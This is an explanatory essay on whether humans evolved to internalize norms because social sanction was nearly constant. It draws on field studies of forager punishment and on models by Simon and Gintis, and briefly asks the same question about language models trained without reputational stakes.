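# Did Norm Internalization Evolve Because Social Sanction Was Constant, and Would It Arise or Last Without It?

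## What is norm internalization, and why does it need an evolutionary explanation?

Norm internalization is the process by which people come to value following a norm for its own sake, so that they follow it even when breaking it would benefit them. Sociologists and developmental psychologists study how this happens as children grow up. Evolutionary theorists ask why humans have this capacity, given that it leads them to pass up gains. Some argue that the capacity, and the guilt that goes with it, evolved because few acts in small groups went without social consequences.

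A woman who finds a wallet on an empty street, with cash and the owner's address inside, may return it because she fears that someone will find out if she keeps it. She may also return it out of habit, or because she values honesty itself and would return it even if she were certain that nobody would ever know. An onlooker could not tell these motives apart, because they lead to different behavior only when circumstances change. Fear no longer gives her a reason to return the wallet once discovery is impossible, and habit may give way once she considers what she could do with the money.

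Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic honesty around the globe*, tested a version of this case 17,303 times in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant handed a transparent wallet, supposedly found in the street, to an employee at the counter of a bank, hotel, museum, post office or public office, and left without giving contact details. Employees contacted the owner of 40 per cent of the wallets that held no money and 51 per cent of those that held the equivalent of $13.45. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the team also tried $94.15. The rate in those countries was 46 per cent with no money, 61 per cent with $13.45 and 72 per cent with $94.15. Neither bystanders nor security cameras explained the gap between wallets with and without money, which counts against fear of discovery as the reason for it. Survey respondents said that keeping a wallet would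 feel more like stealing the more money it held, and the team concluded that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves.

But unlike the woman on the street, the employees were at work, and the assistant knew who had the wallet. They had also just watched someone else decline to keep it, which may have prompted them to do the same, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas. About half of the wallets containing money still went unreported.

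### Norms, sanctions and conscience

A norm is a shared standard of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) counts rules against theft and breaking promises as norms, along with rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation. These rules need not be written down. An injunctive norm is a standard for what people ought to do, while a descriptive norm is what most of them actually do. In a town where everyone condemns littering but most people litter, the injunctive norm is not to litter and the descriptive norm is to litter.

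A sanction is any penalty or reward that others give in response to conduct, from gossip and ridicule to exclusion, violence or praise. Instrumental compliance means following a norm only when one expects to benefit, taking sanctions into account. *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (Gavrilets and Richerson, 2017) draws the usual contrast with a person who has internalized a norm, who follows it as an end in itself and no longer to avoid sanctions.

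Papers differ on what counts as internalized. *How we learn social norms* (2023), which presents a three-stage model of norm learning, counts a norm as internalized if a person holds it as a value, but also if she stores it as "what the majority does" or as a default for uncertain situations. A stored default looks more like the habit in the wallet case than like valuing honesty. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, define internalization as a tendency to follow the majority even at a cost to oneself. This definition requires no values, and it implies that an internalizer in a group of cheats would cheat too. It is convenient for a simulation, but results about such conformists may not apply to people who stay honest when everyone around them lies.

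Internalization also comes in degrees. Deutchman and Yang (2026), in *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, asked 535 people how far they followed various norms for their own sake, how important they thought it was to follow them, and how much an audience would matter. Norms against harm generally scored highest on internalization and mere conventions lowest. The answers are self-reports, and people can easily overestimate their indifference to an audience.

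These theories rely heavily on two emotions, guilt and shame. Guilt is an unpleasant feeling about one's own wrongdoing that can arise even when no one else finds out, and it prompts restraint or repair. Shame is an unpleasant feeling about being devalued by others, or about the prospect of it. In *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions*, Sznycer (2019) argues that shame limits the damage when others learn something discreditable, while guilt corrects for having given too little weight to the welfare of someone who matters. Sznycer and colleagues (2016) found that the acts and traits others judged most harshly also provoked the most shame, with correlations of 0.69 in the United States, 0.79 in India and 0.67 in Israel (1 would be a perfect match). Because shame so closely follows what an audience would think, guilt is the better candidate for a motive that works in private.

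### Two games

Economists and biologists study the cost of good conduct with simple games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can pay a cost *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. Let *c* be 1 and *b* be 3. The first player's payoffs are then:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| First player defects | 3 | 0 |

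Each player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. Two players who care only about their own payoffs therefore both defect and get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

The public goods game extends the problem to a group. *Gene–culture coevolution and the nature of human sociality* (Gintis, 2011) describes a typical version, in which four players receive 20 points each and put any number of them into a common account. The experimenter then gives every player 40 per cent of the account's total. A player who contributes all 20 points gets 8 back, a loss of 12, while the other three gain 24 between them. If all four contribute everything, each finishes with 32 points. But a player who keeps her 20 while the others contribute all of theirs finishes with 44, and the others finish with 24 each. She is a free rider, someone who shares in a common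 benefit without contributing to it.

In a one-shot interaction, the parties will not meet again and no one else learns the outcome. In a repeated interaction, each party can respond to what the other did before, so cooperating can be the better choice even for someone with no scruples. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma above there is a probability *w* of another, and that the second player cooperates until the first defects and never afterwards. If the first player always cooperates, she earns 2 a round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − *w*). If she defects at once, she earns 3 and then nothing. Cooperating therefore earns more if *w* is greater than 1/3, or in general greater than *c*/*b*.

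A calculating player will therefore cooperate for as long as the relationship looks likely to continue, so we can't tell from her cooperation whether she has internalized a norm. One-shot games are more informative. Gintis reports an experiment by Kiyonari and colleagues in which 149 Japanese students played the prisoner's dilemma for real money. When both players chose at the same time, 38 per cent cooperated. Among students who learned that their partner had already cooperated, 62 per cent cooperated, even though it cost them about $5.

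Another experiment that Gintis describes, by the economist Uri Gneezy, tests honesty more directly. One player, the adviser, saw two ways of dividing money and told an anonymous partner, who could not see the amounts, which would earn the partner more. Most advisers expected to be believed. When a lie would gain the adviser 1 and cost the partner 10, 17 per cent lied. When it would gain 1 and cost 1, 36 per cent did, and when it would gain 10 and cost 10, 52 per cent did. Many people will give up some money to avoid lying to a stranger they will never meet, but there is a limit to how much. The rise from 36 to 52 per cent contrasts with the wallet results, in which people were more honest when the stakes were higher. Perhaps keeping a stranger's cash feels more like theft than giving bad advice does.

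### The puzzle

Imagine a population in which some people always obey a norm and others, the calculators, obey only when they expect to benefit. When the threat of sanction makes obedience the better choice, both kinds obey and do equally well. On the remaining occasions, a fraction *q* of the total, calculators break the norm and gain *g* each time, so they average *q* × *g* more per occasion than people who always obey. Pervasive sanction makes *q* small but not zero, and over enough generations even a slight advantage in survival and reproduction can eliminate the type that lacks it. Calculators who judge their chances of being caught correctly, and at no loss to themselves, should therefore have taken over long ago. An evolutionary account has to explain why people are not all like that.

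Some people are fairly close to it. In an experiment by Andreoni and Miller, which Gintis also reports, 176 students divided money between themselves and an anonymous recipient who had no say. Most were not perfectly selfish, but 22.7 per cent were.

*Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* (Kido and Takezawa, 2024) simulates agents that inherit a tendency to give weight to norms as well as to material payoff. In the simulation, selection between individuals always reduces this tendency, so something else has to increase it for norm internalization to evolve.

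Biologists have two well-established explanations of cooperation that need no internalization, kinship and reciprocity. Helping a relative can spread the genes behind the help when *r* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *r* measures relatedness. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the condition holds with the payoffs above (1.5 against 1). Reciprocity works through repeated interaction, as described above. Neither explains the case of the stranger's wallet or norms that help nobody. In *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2021) point out that the same sanctions that sustain cooperation also sustain food taboos, clothing customs and harmful practices such as foot-binding. An evolutionary explanation therefore has to account for people's readiness to adopt whatever the local rules are, and not only for kindness.

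### Genes, culture and groups

Many theorists look for the missing evolutionary pressure in gene-culture coevolution, the process in which inherited traits and socially learned practices shape each other's evolution. Cooking is the standard example. People learn to cook from others and have no inborn ability to do it. Once cooking had spread, large guts and powerful jaws were no longer worth the energy they used. Henrich and Muthukrishna recount that natural selection then favoured the small stomachs, short colons and weak jaw muscles that now leave humans dependent on cooked food.

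They propose that norms changed the mind in a similar way. In groups that shared food and punished theft, people who could not learn the rules or control themselves lost hunting partners, mates and allies, and in extreme cases their lives. Genes that made norms easier to learn and keep would have spread, and populations of good norm-learners could then sustain more norms. On this view, the result is a norm psychology, the set of mental capacities people use to detect, learn, follow and enforce norms.

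Another candidate is group selection, the spread of a trait because groups with more of it outlast or outgrow other groups. It can favour a trait that puts its bearers at a disadvantage inside every group. In a made-up example, everyone starts with two offspring, and each cooperator gives up one to produce five extra offspring for the group, shared equally among its ten members. One group has eight cooperators and two defectors, and the other has two cooperators and eight defectors. In the first group, cooperators have 5 offspring each and defectors 6. In the second, cooperators have 2 and defectors 3. The cooperators' share falls in both groups, from 80 to 77 per cent and from 20 to 14 per cent. But the first group grows so much faster that cooperators' share of the whole population rises from 50 to 55 per cent. If each group had five cooperators instead, their overall share would fall from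 50 to 44 per cent.

Group selection depends on differences between groups, and migration reduces them. This is the main reason many biologists doubt that group selection has had much effect on human genes. Henrich and Muthukrishna accept that migration is a problem for genetic group selection but think culture is less affected, because the children of immigrants usually grow up with local customs. On a scale where 0 means no difference between groups and 1 means that all variation lies between them, they put cultural differences between four Kenyan tribes at roughly 0.1 to 0.2, and genetic differences between comparable African populations at about 0.002. In their account, sanctions within the group deal with free riders, and competition between groups only determines which of many enforceable norms spread. This defence is reasonable, but it does not explain why individuals internalize norms,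 since a group can prosper from good norms even if its members follow them only when someone is watching.

### Two timescales

The word "internalization" can refer to an evolutionary change or to a change within one person's life. Over thousands of generations, selection may have built a capacity to take up norms as ends in themselves. A person then uses that capacity, over a few years, to take up the norms of a particular community, such as a Hadza camp or a Berlin suburb.

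Gintis argues that because learning takes time and effort, it is efficient for genes to encode whatever stays constant in the environment and for individuals to learn what changes within their lifetimes. Applied to norms, this suggests that if sanctions were always present but their content varied from place to place, selection would favour an inherited readiness to absorb norms, and the norms themselves would be learned. Kido and Takezawa's simulation includes both learning and selection. Agents live for 40 rounds in groups of 16 and revise their conduct during their lives, while the inherited weight they give to norms changes only by selection, over 30,000 generations.

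Learning within a life is the easier of the two to observe. House and colleagues, whose study Henrich and Muthukrishna summarize, gave 833 children and 255 adults in eight societies a choice between two rewards for themselves and one each for themselves and an anonymous partner. As the children grew older, their choices moved towards those of the adults around them, so the differences between societies grew. This shows children acquiring a local standard, but it is less clear whether they would keep to it after moving somewhere with other standards. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology in the evolution of human groups* (Kish Bar-On and Lamm, 2023) contrasts the usual view, that internalized norms rarely change, with social identity theory, a school of social psychology that explains norm-following by people's wish to belong. If social identity theory is right, people can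 drop a norm quickly when they change groups.

The split between inherited capacity and learned content is open to dispute. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) argues that the genetically inherited part consists of general-purpose learning processes found in many species, and that people acquire the mental processes specific to norms from their culture. If so, constant sanction could have shaped how communities bring up children without having much effect on genes.

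Keeping the two timescales apart matters because it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. If adults stay honest for years after all sanctions stop, then a learned norm can last that long without sanctions, but the capacity to learn it might still not have evolved in a world without them.

### Agents with no reputation to lose

The same two questions, about origin and persistence, arise for artificial agents. Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, in two main stages. In the first, a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of mostly human writing, and so learns to imitate how people write, including about promises, theft and guilt. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a reward function scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring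 behaviour more likely. Each attempt is a self-contained episode, after which the model normally starts afresh with no memory of it. The scores change the model, but ordinarily no other party remembers how it behaved in one episode and treats it differently in the next.

Such training lacks lasting reputational stakes, meaning consequences that an agent faces in later interactions because others remember or hear about what it did. In the evolutionary accounts, human ancestors faced these stakes in nearly every encounter. Would an agent trained without them internalize norms? If it had picked up something like internalization by imitating people, would that last?

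## Was social sanction close to constant in small groups?

The claim that human ancestors faced reputational stakes in nearly every encounter implies that *q*, the fraction of occasions on which a person gains by breaking a norm, was close to zero for most of human evolution. Nobody has measured *q* in any society, but anthropologists have notes of conversations, records of disputes and about a century of field reports. These support some parts of the claim much better than others.

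"Constant sanction" can mean constant observation, talk, punishment or loss of partners. Suppose a hunter eats the best part of a kill before carrying the rest back to camp. Someone may see him, and people may talk about it. Someone may punish him by shouting at him, demanding payment or hitting him, or others may quietly stop sharing with him and look elsewhere for a son-in-law. Any of these can happen without the next, and people can gossip about a theft that nobody saw. Theorists need to know which was common, because some models of internalization assume that group members punish one another, while others assume only long relationships that a person would be sorry to lose. The evidence is best for talk, fairly good for the loss of partners, mixed for punishment and weakest for observation.

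### Boehm's account of conscience

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm made the best-known case for punishment in his book *Moral Origins* (2012). He surveyed field reports on 50 societies of mobile hunter-gatherers, of a type he thinks was common in the late Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. *The moral consequences of social selection* (Boehm, 2014) gives 45 reports, from 24 of the 50 societies, of groups killing one of their own members for an offence.

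| Offence | Reports of execution |
|---|---|
| Intimidating the group (sorcery, repeated murder, tyranny, psychotic aggression) | 21 |
| Sexual offences | 6 |
| Endangering the group by breaking a taboo | 5 |
| Theft, or cheating when sharing meat | 2 |
| Other offences, including betrayal to outsiders | 4 |
| Offence not specified | 7 |

Sanctions begin with gossip and escalate through criticism, ridicule and ostracism to execution, which most offenders never face. A moderate bully usually backs down when others confront him, and the group kills only the few who won't. Bands seldom execute thieves or cheats. Boehm found that all ten societies in a subsample punished theft in some way, but only about half punished lying or cheating. In the rest, people mostly protected themselves from cheats by avoiding them.

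Boehm argues that these sanctions selected for a conscience. Of two equally aggressive men, the one who could control himself stayed alive and kept his partners. Chimpanzees occasionally gang up on a high-ranking male and drive him out or kill him, so our common ancestor with them may have had some capacity for this, which weapons and moral rules then made more effective. Boehm thinks the pressure rose sharply about 250,000 years ago, when humans in Africa began to hunt medium-sized animals such as antelope. An antelope, unlike an elephant, was too small to feed everyone if a dominant male took all he wanted, so bands had to restrain such males. He believes the genetic basis of conscience was complete by 100,000 to 150,000 years ago. His account does not need group selection, because individual offenders bear the losses.

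But the conscience Boehm describes only partly matches internalization. He follows the biologist Richard Alexander in treating it as feedback that keeps people to the group's rules except when breaking them would benefit them, which amounts to good calculation. Boehm adds that conscience also lets people absorb values such as generosity and judge themselves by them, which is much closer to internalization. Sanctions alone, though, would favour anything that keeps a person out of trouble, including accurate calculation.

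Execution was also too rare to be a constant sanction. The survey found fewer than one report per society, in records covering roughly a century. Boehm replies that these records are incomplete and predicts that a record of ten thousand years would show executions of bullies in every society of mobile hunter-gatherers. If he is right, the pressure was universal, but many people would have lived their lives without seeing an execution. The threat may have mattered more from day to day than the killings themselves.

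### Wrangham's execution hypothesis

In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, the primatologist Richard Wrangham (2021) builds on Boehm's idea that group members became efficient executioners of antisocial individuals. He argues that groups planned together to kill domineering men, which selected against reactive aggression (hot-tempered responses to provocation), and that humans in effect domesticated themselves this way.

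The comparison with domestic animals makes the idea testable. Breeders who selected silver foxes only for tameness produced tame foxes within a few generations, along with a set of other changes in behaviour and body. *Group selection in every way except using the words*, a critique of Wrangham's book on the subject, notes that the same set seems to appear in all domesticated species, so researchers can look for it in humans and estimate when it arose. Wrangham (2021) finds signs of the change in fossils from about 300,000 years ago, at the origin of *Homo sapiens*. He argues that from then on an alliance of adult men held the power of life and death over everyone in the group and used it to further its own interests. Those men would have punished whatever displeased them, including conduct that harmed nobody else.

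The cross-cultural evidence on execution is mixed. Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023), in *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, coded one ethnographic document for each of 131 largely non-industrial societies and found execution in 34 per cent of them. Execution was moderately more common in stratified societies than in egalitarian ones, which fits poorly with a theory about egalitarian bands. But it was also moderately more common in societies that, like most mobile foragers, did not store food.

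Even if Wrangham is right, his hypothesis explains a calm temperament better than it explains private honesty, because a man who never loses his temper may still steal when he is alone.

### Criticism among the Ju/'hoansi

The best evidence on ordinary sanctions comes from the Ju/'hoansi, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari in Botswana and Namibia. In *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, Wiessner (2005) analysed 308 conversations, about half from 1974 and half from 1996 and 1997. She sat with groups of more than three people for three or four hours at a time and took notes on everything they discussed. People criticised someone's conduct in 171 conversations (56 per cent) and praised someone in 22 (7 per cent), only once for generosity. Wiessner suggests that praise threatens equality, because thanking someone for sharing implies that sharing is more than routine.

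The targets usually knew about the criticism. In 69 per cent of cases they were present or within earshot, and in another 21 per cent close relatives were there and would pass it on. At night a single loud complaint could reach every hearth in the camp. About a fifth of the criticism was mockery, joking or mime, often as a first warning. When two men ignored teasing about their boasting, it turned into harsh criticism over the following days. People then refused to share meat with one of them, and he left for a few weeks. The other man slaughtered one of his few cows and gave the meat away.

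Such material consequences were much less common than talk. In 39 per cent of the 171 cases the target heard the message and made no visible response, and in 26 per cent the critics only rallied opinion against the offender. Nineteen cases, or 11 per cent, ended more harshly: five in a refusal to share or interact, seven in someone leaving for days, weeks or months, five in violence and two in ostracism. The true figure is probably higher, because people who complained harshly were unlikely to share with the target until they had calmed down, and Wiessner notes that her method misses those who withdrew help without saying anything.

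Of 124 cases of group punishment, only 11 had bad consequences for the punishers, ranging from tension to the loss of a camp member. Punishment was not especially effective either, since only 18 cases led to visible reform or a promise of it. Criticism was so common that it did little lasting damage. Camp members whom others regarded as "strong" were criticized about twice as much as average members and still kept their good reputations. Some criticism was also undeserved, as the Ju/'hoansi themselves attributed 6 per cent of the complaints to jealousy.

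The 56 per cent is the share of conversations that contained criticism, not the chance that an offence led to criticism, because a single offence could come up in several conversations. Wiessner also chose to record larger gatherings, where criticism may be more or less common than between two people. Her notes show that the Ju/'hoansi talked about one another's conduct very often, but they cannot show how many offences nobody mentioned.

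It is harder to say how typical the Ju/'hoansi are. Garfield and colleagues found reputational punishment in only 25 per cent of the documents they coded, less often than physical punishment, material punishment or execution. But longer documents contained more evidence of every kind of punishment, so many of the gaps are probably ethnographers' omissions. Contrary to the team's prediction, reputational punishment was more common in egalitarian societies and in those without food storage. Mobile foragers have both features, so this result supports the idea that talk was an important sanction in bands.

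### Do bystanders punish?

A victim who hits back protects only himself, and a weak victim may not dare. For sanction to be nearly constant, other people have to be willing to punish someone who has wronged somebody else. Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues (2008), in *More ‘altruistic’ punishment in larger societies*, compared how people in a range of societies played economic games and found more of this third-party punishment in larger societies. One would expect the opposite if it had been central to life in small groups. However, games between anonymous players are a poor imitation of camp life, where everyone knows the victim and the offender.

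Strong reciprocity is the willingness to make sacrifices to reward fair conduct and punish unfair conduct, with no prospect of a return. In *Strong reciprocity is real, but there is no evidence that uncoordinated costly punishment sustains cooperation*, the philosopher Francesco Guala (2012) accepts that people behave this way in experiments. He argues, however, that field studies do not show that such punishment sustains cooperation in real societies, and that nobody has rigorously measured its harms and benefits there. This is a strong objection to theories that rely on individuals making sacrifices to punish. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that people faced frequent sanctions, because people risk little when they mock or avoid someone, or when a large group of them attacks one man.

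The most detailed test comes from the Mentawai, who hunt, raise pigs and grow sago and fruit on the Indonesian island of Siberut. When someone steals a pig or commits adultery, the victim usually demands a payment called *tulou*. Singh and Garfield (2022) collected 444 cases of wrongdoing, mostly through interviews with 95 people, and kept the 302 with reliable details. Offenders paid in 249 of them. No one other than the victim or the victim's spouse or close kin demanded payment in any of those 249 cases. Four offenders refused to pay, and each time the victim or immediate family seized property from them. The researchers also found no one shunning offenders who failed to pay, though they admit that shunning is harder to detect.

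Outsiders acted as mediators instead. About half of the cases with enough information involved a mediator, often an elder or a shaman, and about three-quarters of the unofficial mediators belonged to neither side's clan. About 17 per cent of offences led to no payment. Payment was less likely when both parties came from the same clan, where the relationship could survive the offence without payment. Singh and Garfield conclude that the payments serve mainly to repair the relationship between offender and victim.

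In *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies*, Fitouchi and Singh found a similar pattern among the Kiowa, mounted foragers of North America, and the Nuer, cattle herders of South Sudan. Third parties punished only 6.6 per cent of the Kiowa offences. Third parties who became involved were mostly trying to end the conflict.

The most recent comparison seems to contradict all this. In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues coded 3,961 passages from the ethnographic record of 60 societies. They estimated that third parties punished offenders in 94 per cent of the societies, while victims did so in only 67 per cent. Third parties also punished offenders among hunter-gatherers. Among the Mbuti of the Congo Basin, the whole camp used ridicule and ostracism, and occasionally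 force. Among the Copper Inuit of the Arctic, the community chose an avenger after a homicide.

Zachary Garfield is an author of both the Mentawai study and the 60-society study, and their findings conflict less than they seem to. The larger study counts any cost imposed by someone other than the victim, including ridicule, and treats the victim's relatives as third parties, whereas the Mentawai study groups close relatives with the victim. The larger study also records whether a practice exists, and two confirmed passages were enough to count a society. The Mentawai study measures how often the practice occurs. The larger study's passages came from a search for text about offences and sanctions, so they provide little evidence about offences to which nobody responded. Most small societies probably have some form of collective punishment and use it for a minority of offences. In both studies,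 lone bystanders rarely or never punish someone on principle for wronging a stranger.

### Losing partners

For many everyday faults, the main sanction seems to be the loss of partners. Wiessner found that only 14 per cent of the issues the Ju/'hoansi raised concerned stinginess, greed or laziness, although she had expected free riders to attract a lot of criticism. Only 5 of those 32 complaints were about low effort, even though every camp had capable people who produced far less than others. The Ju/'hoansi mostly left these people alone, but they had low standing, fewer chances to marry and fewer partners in *xaro*, a system of delayed gift exchange that gave people access to food and water in other areas when their own ran short. The Mentawai also rely heavily on sharing food, yet Singh and Garfield found that they almost never demanded payment from people who failed to share.

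Among the Aché, foragers in South America, when the head of a family was sick or injured, the family received more help if it had been generous in the past, according to research that Boehm cites. Families that had been well off but stingy received less. A stingy person could therefore go unpunished for years and then receive less help in an emergency, when the lack of it might be fatal.

Unlike punishment, partner loss requires nobody to take a risk for the common good, because each person simply picks a better partner. It is less useful for policing single acts, because partners respond to what they believe about someone's general character, and one hidden theft may not change that belief. There is good evidence that people lose partners over offences, but little on how often, because nobody has tracked this the way Wiessner tracked criticism.

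### Hiding and moving away

In an earlier article, Boehm describes vigilance by the group as universal, and camp life certainly made secrecy difficult. Wiessner's Ju/'hoansi lived in open camps of 20 to 40 people and shared food every day, but they still hid things. People repeatedly accused one ageing village leader of hiding what he had, and they kept bringing up how much tea and sugar he secretly consumed. Whole families sometimes moved to remote land or built their huts apart from the others, so they no longer took part in the daily sharing. Their neighbours condemned this more consistently than almost anything else, perhaps because it made it hard to demand anything from those families.

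People also lacked information about motives. The Ju/'hoansi told Wiessner that they hesitated to join complaints between relatives because they "do not know their hearts", meaning they could not tell why someone had failed to give. A person with a plausible excuse could therefore break a norm openly without being sanctioned.

A Mentawai case shows that suspicion can fall far short of proof. A man bought a pig from his great-uncle, ate it, and then began to suspect that the pig had already belonged to him. He said so publicly and then confronted the great-uncle, asking only for a replacement. The great-uncle offered to undergo a ritual that, by local belief, kills liars. The accuser backed down, stressing that they were the only members of their clan in the community. If the great-uncle was guilty, he faced gossip and an awkward visit but did not have to replace the pig.

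The Mentawai charge more for offences that the culprit tried to hide, so concealment must be common enough for them to have a rule about it. Their rule of thumb sets the payment for theft at twice the value of what was taken. A thief who steals a pig worth *v* therefore gains *v* if nobody finds out and loses *v* if he has to pay. In material terms, he gains on average whenever the chance of having to pay is below one half. The surcharge for hidden offences lowers that threshold, and the loss of trust lowers it further. Even so, moderate sanctions deter someone who weighs gains against losses only if detection is fairly likely.

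None of these studies can show how likely it was. Wiessner recorded offences that people talked about, and Singh and Garfield asked about offences that people knew of. Neither study includes undiscovered offences, which make up much of *q*, so no amount of data on known offences is enough to estimate *q*.

Moving between camps weakens some sanctions and strengthens others. Among the Ju/'hoansi, news of criticism rarely travelled outside the camp unless it involved violence, sexual misconduct or an amusing story about a boaster or a drunk, so someone who moved could leave many smaller faults behind. One group of families that was no longer welcome settled 9 kilometres away and was soon on good terms with its former hosts. One of the best hunters in the area went into exile in the hills after people accused him of incest, and two decades later he was again a respected member of the community.

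But the victims of a bad neighbour could also move, and a good name was useful in more places. Reputations for hunting, healing and generous exchange spread beyond the camp, and *xaro* partnerships reached as far as 150 kilometres. Boehm relies on this spread when he argues that a generous person can expect help from whatever band he later lives in. Wiessner's evidence suggests that people who changed camps were still known for major offences and conspicuous virtues, but often not for petty cheating.

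### Living foragers and the Pleistocene

Every study here describes people of the last century or so, none of whom lived as their ancestors had. The Ju/'hoansi of 1974 got 90 to 95 per cent of their food from hunting and gathering, but they had been in regular contact with herders since at least the 1930s. By the 1990s they lived in permanent villages and foraged for only about 30 per cent of their subsistence. Wiessner reports that homicide rose enormously between 1993 and 2003, as alcohol spread, and that offenders often faced few consequences. Sanctions that had worked in mobile camps could evidently fail within a generation. The Mentawai are farmers who belong to clans and have government officials who help settle disputes, so they are an even less direct guide to Pleistocene bands.

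Foragers also differ from one another. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) argues that the societies anthropologists call egalitarian vary in ways that matter for reconstructing human evolution, and it questions the habit of treating the Ju/'hoansi as typical. Boehm's survey of 50 societies is less vulnerable to this problem than a study of any single society, but its results depend on his judgment of which living societies resemble Pleistocene ones.

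Punishment may also change too quickly for the particular sanctions of a modern band to be strong evidence for those of a band 100,000 years ago. Garfield and colleagues tested whether societies with a shared cultural ancestry punish in similar ways. Ancestry accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in evidence for reputational punishment and 6 per cent for execution, which suggests that customs of punishment can diverge widely among related societies.

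Reasoning from the conditions that mobile foragers share is safer. They live in small camps without police or courts, and they depend on other people's food when their own hunting fails. Pleistocene foragers very probably lived this way too, so it is likely that they gossiped and that a bad reputation could lead others to refuse them help. But we can't infer from this how often one of them was alone with meat from a hunt.

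## How could a capacity to take up norms as goals spread by natural selection?

A hunter who was sometimes alone with meat lost food each time a scruple stopped him from eating it. Selection could still have favoured the scruple if it came with a trait whose benefits outweighed the lost meat. Herbert Simon, a professor of computer science and psychology, and the economist Herbert Gintis both proposed that this trait was the ability to learn from other people. Their arguments depend much less on constant sanction than Boehm's does.

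### A tax on learning

Simon (1990), in *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism*, started from the fact that humans need years of care and learn most of what they know from others. He called the readiness to accept such teaching docility. Docile people pick up skills and knowledge, so they can avoid hot stoves without having touched one. They also pick up "proper behaviors", which win them support from others that they need, because in most societies people cannot count on food and shelter without the consent of those around them.

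Let *X* be the number of children a person would have without any of this, and *d* the extra children that docility brings. Suppose society also teaches docile people some altruism, which costs each of them *c* children and adds *b* children across the population. If docile altruists make up a share *p* of the population, the average numbers of children are:

- docile altruist: *X* + *d* − *c* + *bp*
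- selfish person: *X* + *bp*

Everyone receives the benefit *bp*, so it doesn't affect whether altruists or selfish people have more children. Altruists have more whenever *d* is greater than *c*. With *X* = 2, *d* = 0.5, *c* = 0.2, *b* = 1 and *p* = 0.5, altruists average 2.8 children and selfish people 2.5. If docility brought no benefit (*d* = 0), altruists would average 2.3.

Simon compares *c* to a tax on the gains from docility. Society can collect it because people have neither the time nor the knowledge to check everything they learn. Many believe that less cholesterol would be good for them without being able to judge the medical evidence, and someone who insisted on checking every such belief would lose much of the benefit of learning from others. Guilt and shame help to collect the tax even when people realize that an act is altruistic, and guilt works whether or not anyone finds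 out. Voting is one of Simon's examples of a small demand. A single vote almost never changes the result, but a society can teach its members to make this very small sacrifice.

The tax has to start low, while few people are docile. Simon calculates that a society grows fastest in the long run if it stops raising its demands at the point where one more unit of sacrifice brings others 1/*p* units of benefit, where *p* is the docile share of the population. The required return is tenfold when a tenth of the population is docile and twofold when half is.

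Sanction contributes to *d*, which consists partly of other people's approval and help. But only the average gain matters, so nobody has to be watched constantly. The argument is more vulnerable in its reliance on good teaching. *Simon's Selection Theory*, a review of the argument, examines his assumption that social organizations know better than individuals. Where they do not, *d* may be too small to offset the tax. Simon also concedes that people who could fake proper behaviour undetected would reduce the altruists' advantage. He expects deception to have severe limits but does not model it.

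### A gene for internalizing

In Simon's equations, docile altruists are a single type. Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, separates the inherited capacity from the norms that people acquire with it. Each person in his model has two copies of a gene with two versions (alleles). People with at least one copy of the first allele can internalize norms, and people with none cannot. The capacity places physical and mental demands on a person, which multiply their fitness (expected number of offspring) by 1 − *u*. A useful norm, such as good hygiene or planning ahead, multiplies fitness by 1 + *t*.

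| Type of person | Fitness |
|---|---|
| Can internalize and has the useful norm | (1 − *u*)(1 + *t*) |
| Can internalize but lacks the norm | 1 − *u* |
| Cannot internalize | 1 |

Couples form at random, and children inherit one allele from each parent. If only one parent has the norm, a child who can internalize norms has a 50 per cent chance of taking it up at home. Children who don't take it up at home may get it from the wider community, with a probability equal to *γ* (gamma) times the share of the population that has the norm. For example, if *γ* is 0.3 and half the population has the norm, 15 per cent of these children take it up.

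When (1 + *t*)(1 − *u*) is greater than 1, internalizers with the norm have more children than people who cannot internalize. Gintis's analysis indicates that a population made up entirely of them is then stable, and extensive simulations found no exception. Internalizers have more difficulty spreading when they are rare, because a rare internalizer nearly always has children with someone who cannot internalize. Half of those children inherit the allele, and only half of the children who inherit it learn the norm at home. The internalizer therefore passes on both the allele and the norm to a quarter of his children, and needs twice the usual number of children to replace himself. So the state without internalization becomes unstable only when (1 + *t*)(1 − *u*) is greater than 2.

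With *t* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.1, the product is 1.35. Among people who cannot internalize, 100 internalizers with the norm would leave about 68 like themselves in the next generation and 46 in the one after, and the combination would eventually die out. But if everyone already internalized the norm, that state would also persist. With *t* = 1.5 and the same *u*, the product is 2.25, so 100 would leave about 113, and the combination would spread even if only a few people had it at first.

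But *t* = 1.5 means that the norm gives people two and a half times as many children, which is implausible for hygiene. It is more plausible if the "norm" stands for everything a young forager has to learn. Gintis also lists conditions that make it easier for the capacity to begin spreading. Internalizers may tend to marry each other, parents may pass on the norm more reliably than its absence, or the mental equipment for internalizing may be useful for other things, in which case *u* is negative.

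In his later review, Gintis suggests how the process could have begun. Once a culture became so complex that learning it took all of childhood, elders had to impose the lessons, because hunting and preparing food bring a small child no immediate reward. Children who responded to their teachers' rewards and penalties grew up more skilled and had more children. People could later use the same capacity to absorb moral values. In this account, sanctions serve mainly to teach children skills, so adults must pay attention to children, but nobody has to keep watch over the adults.

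### The hitchhiking norm

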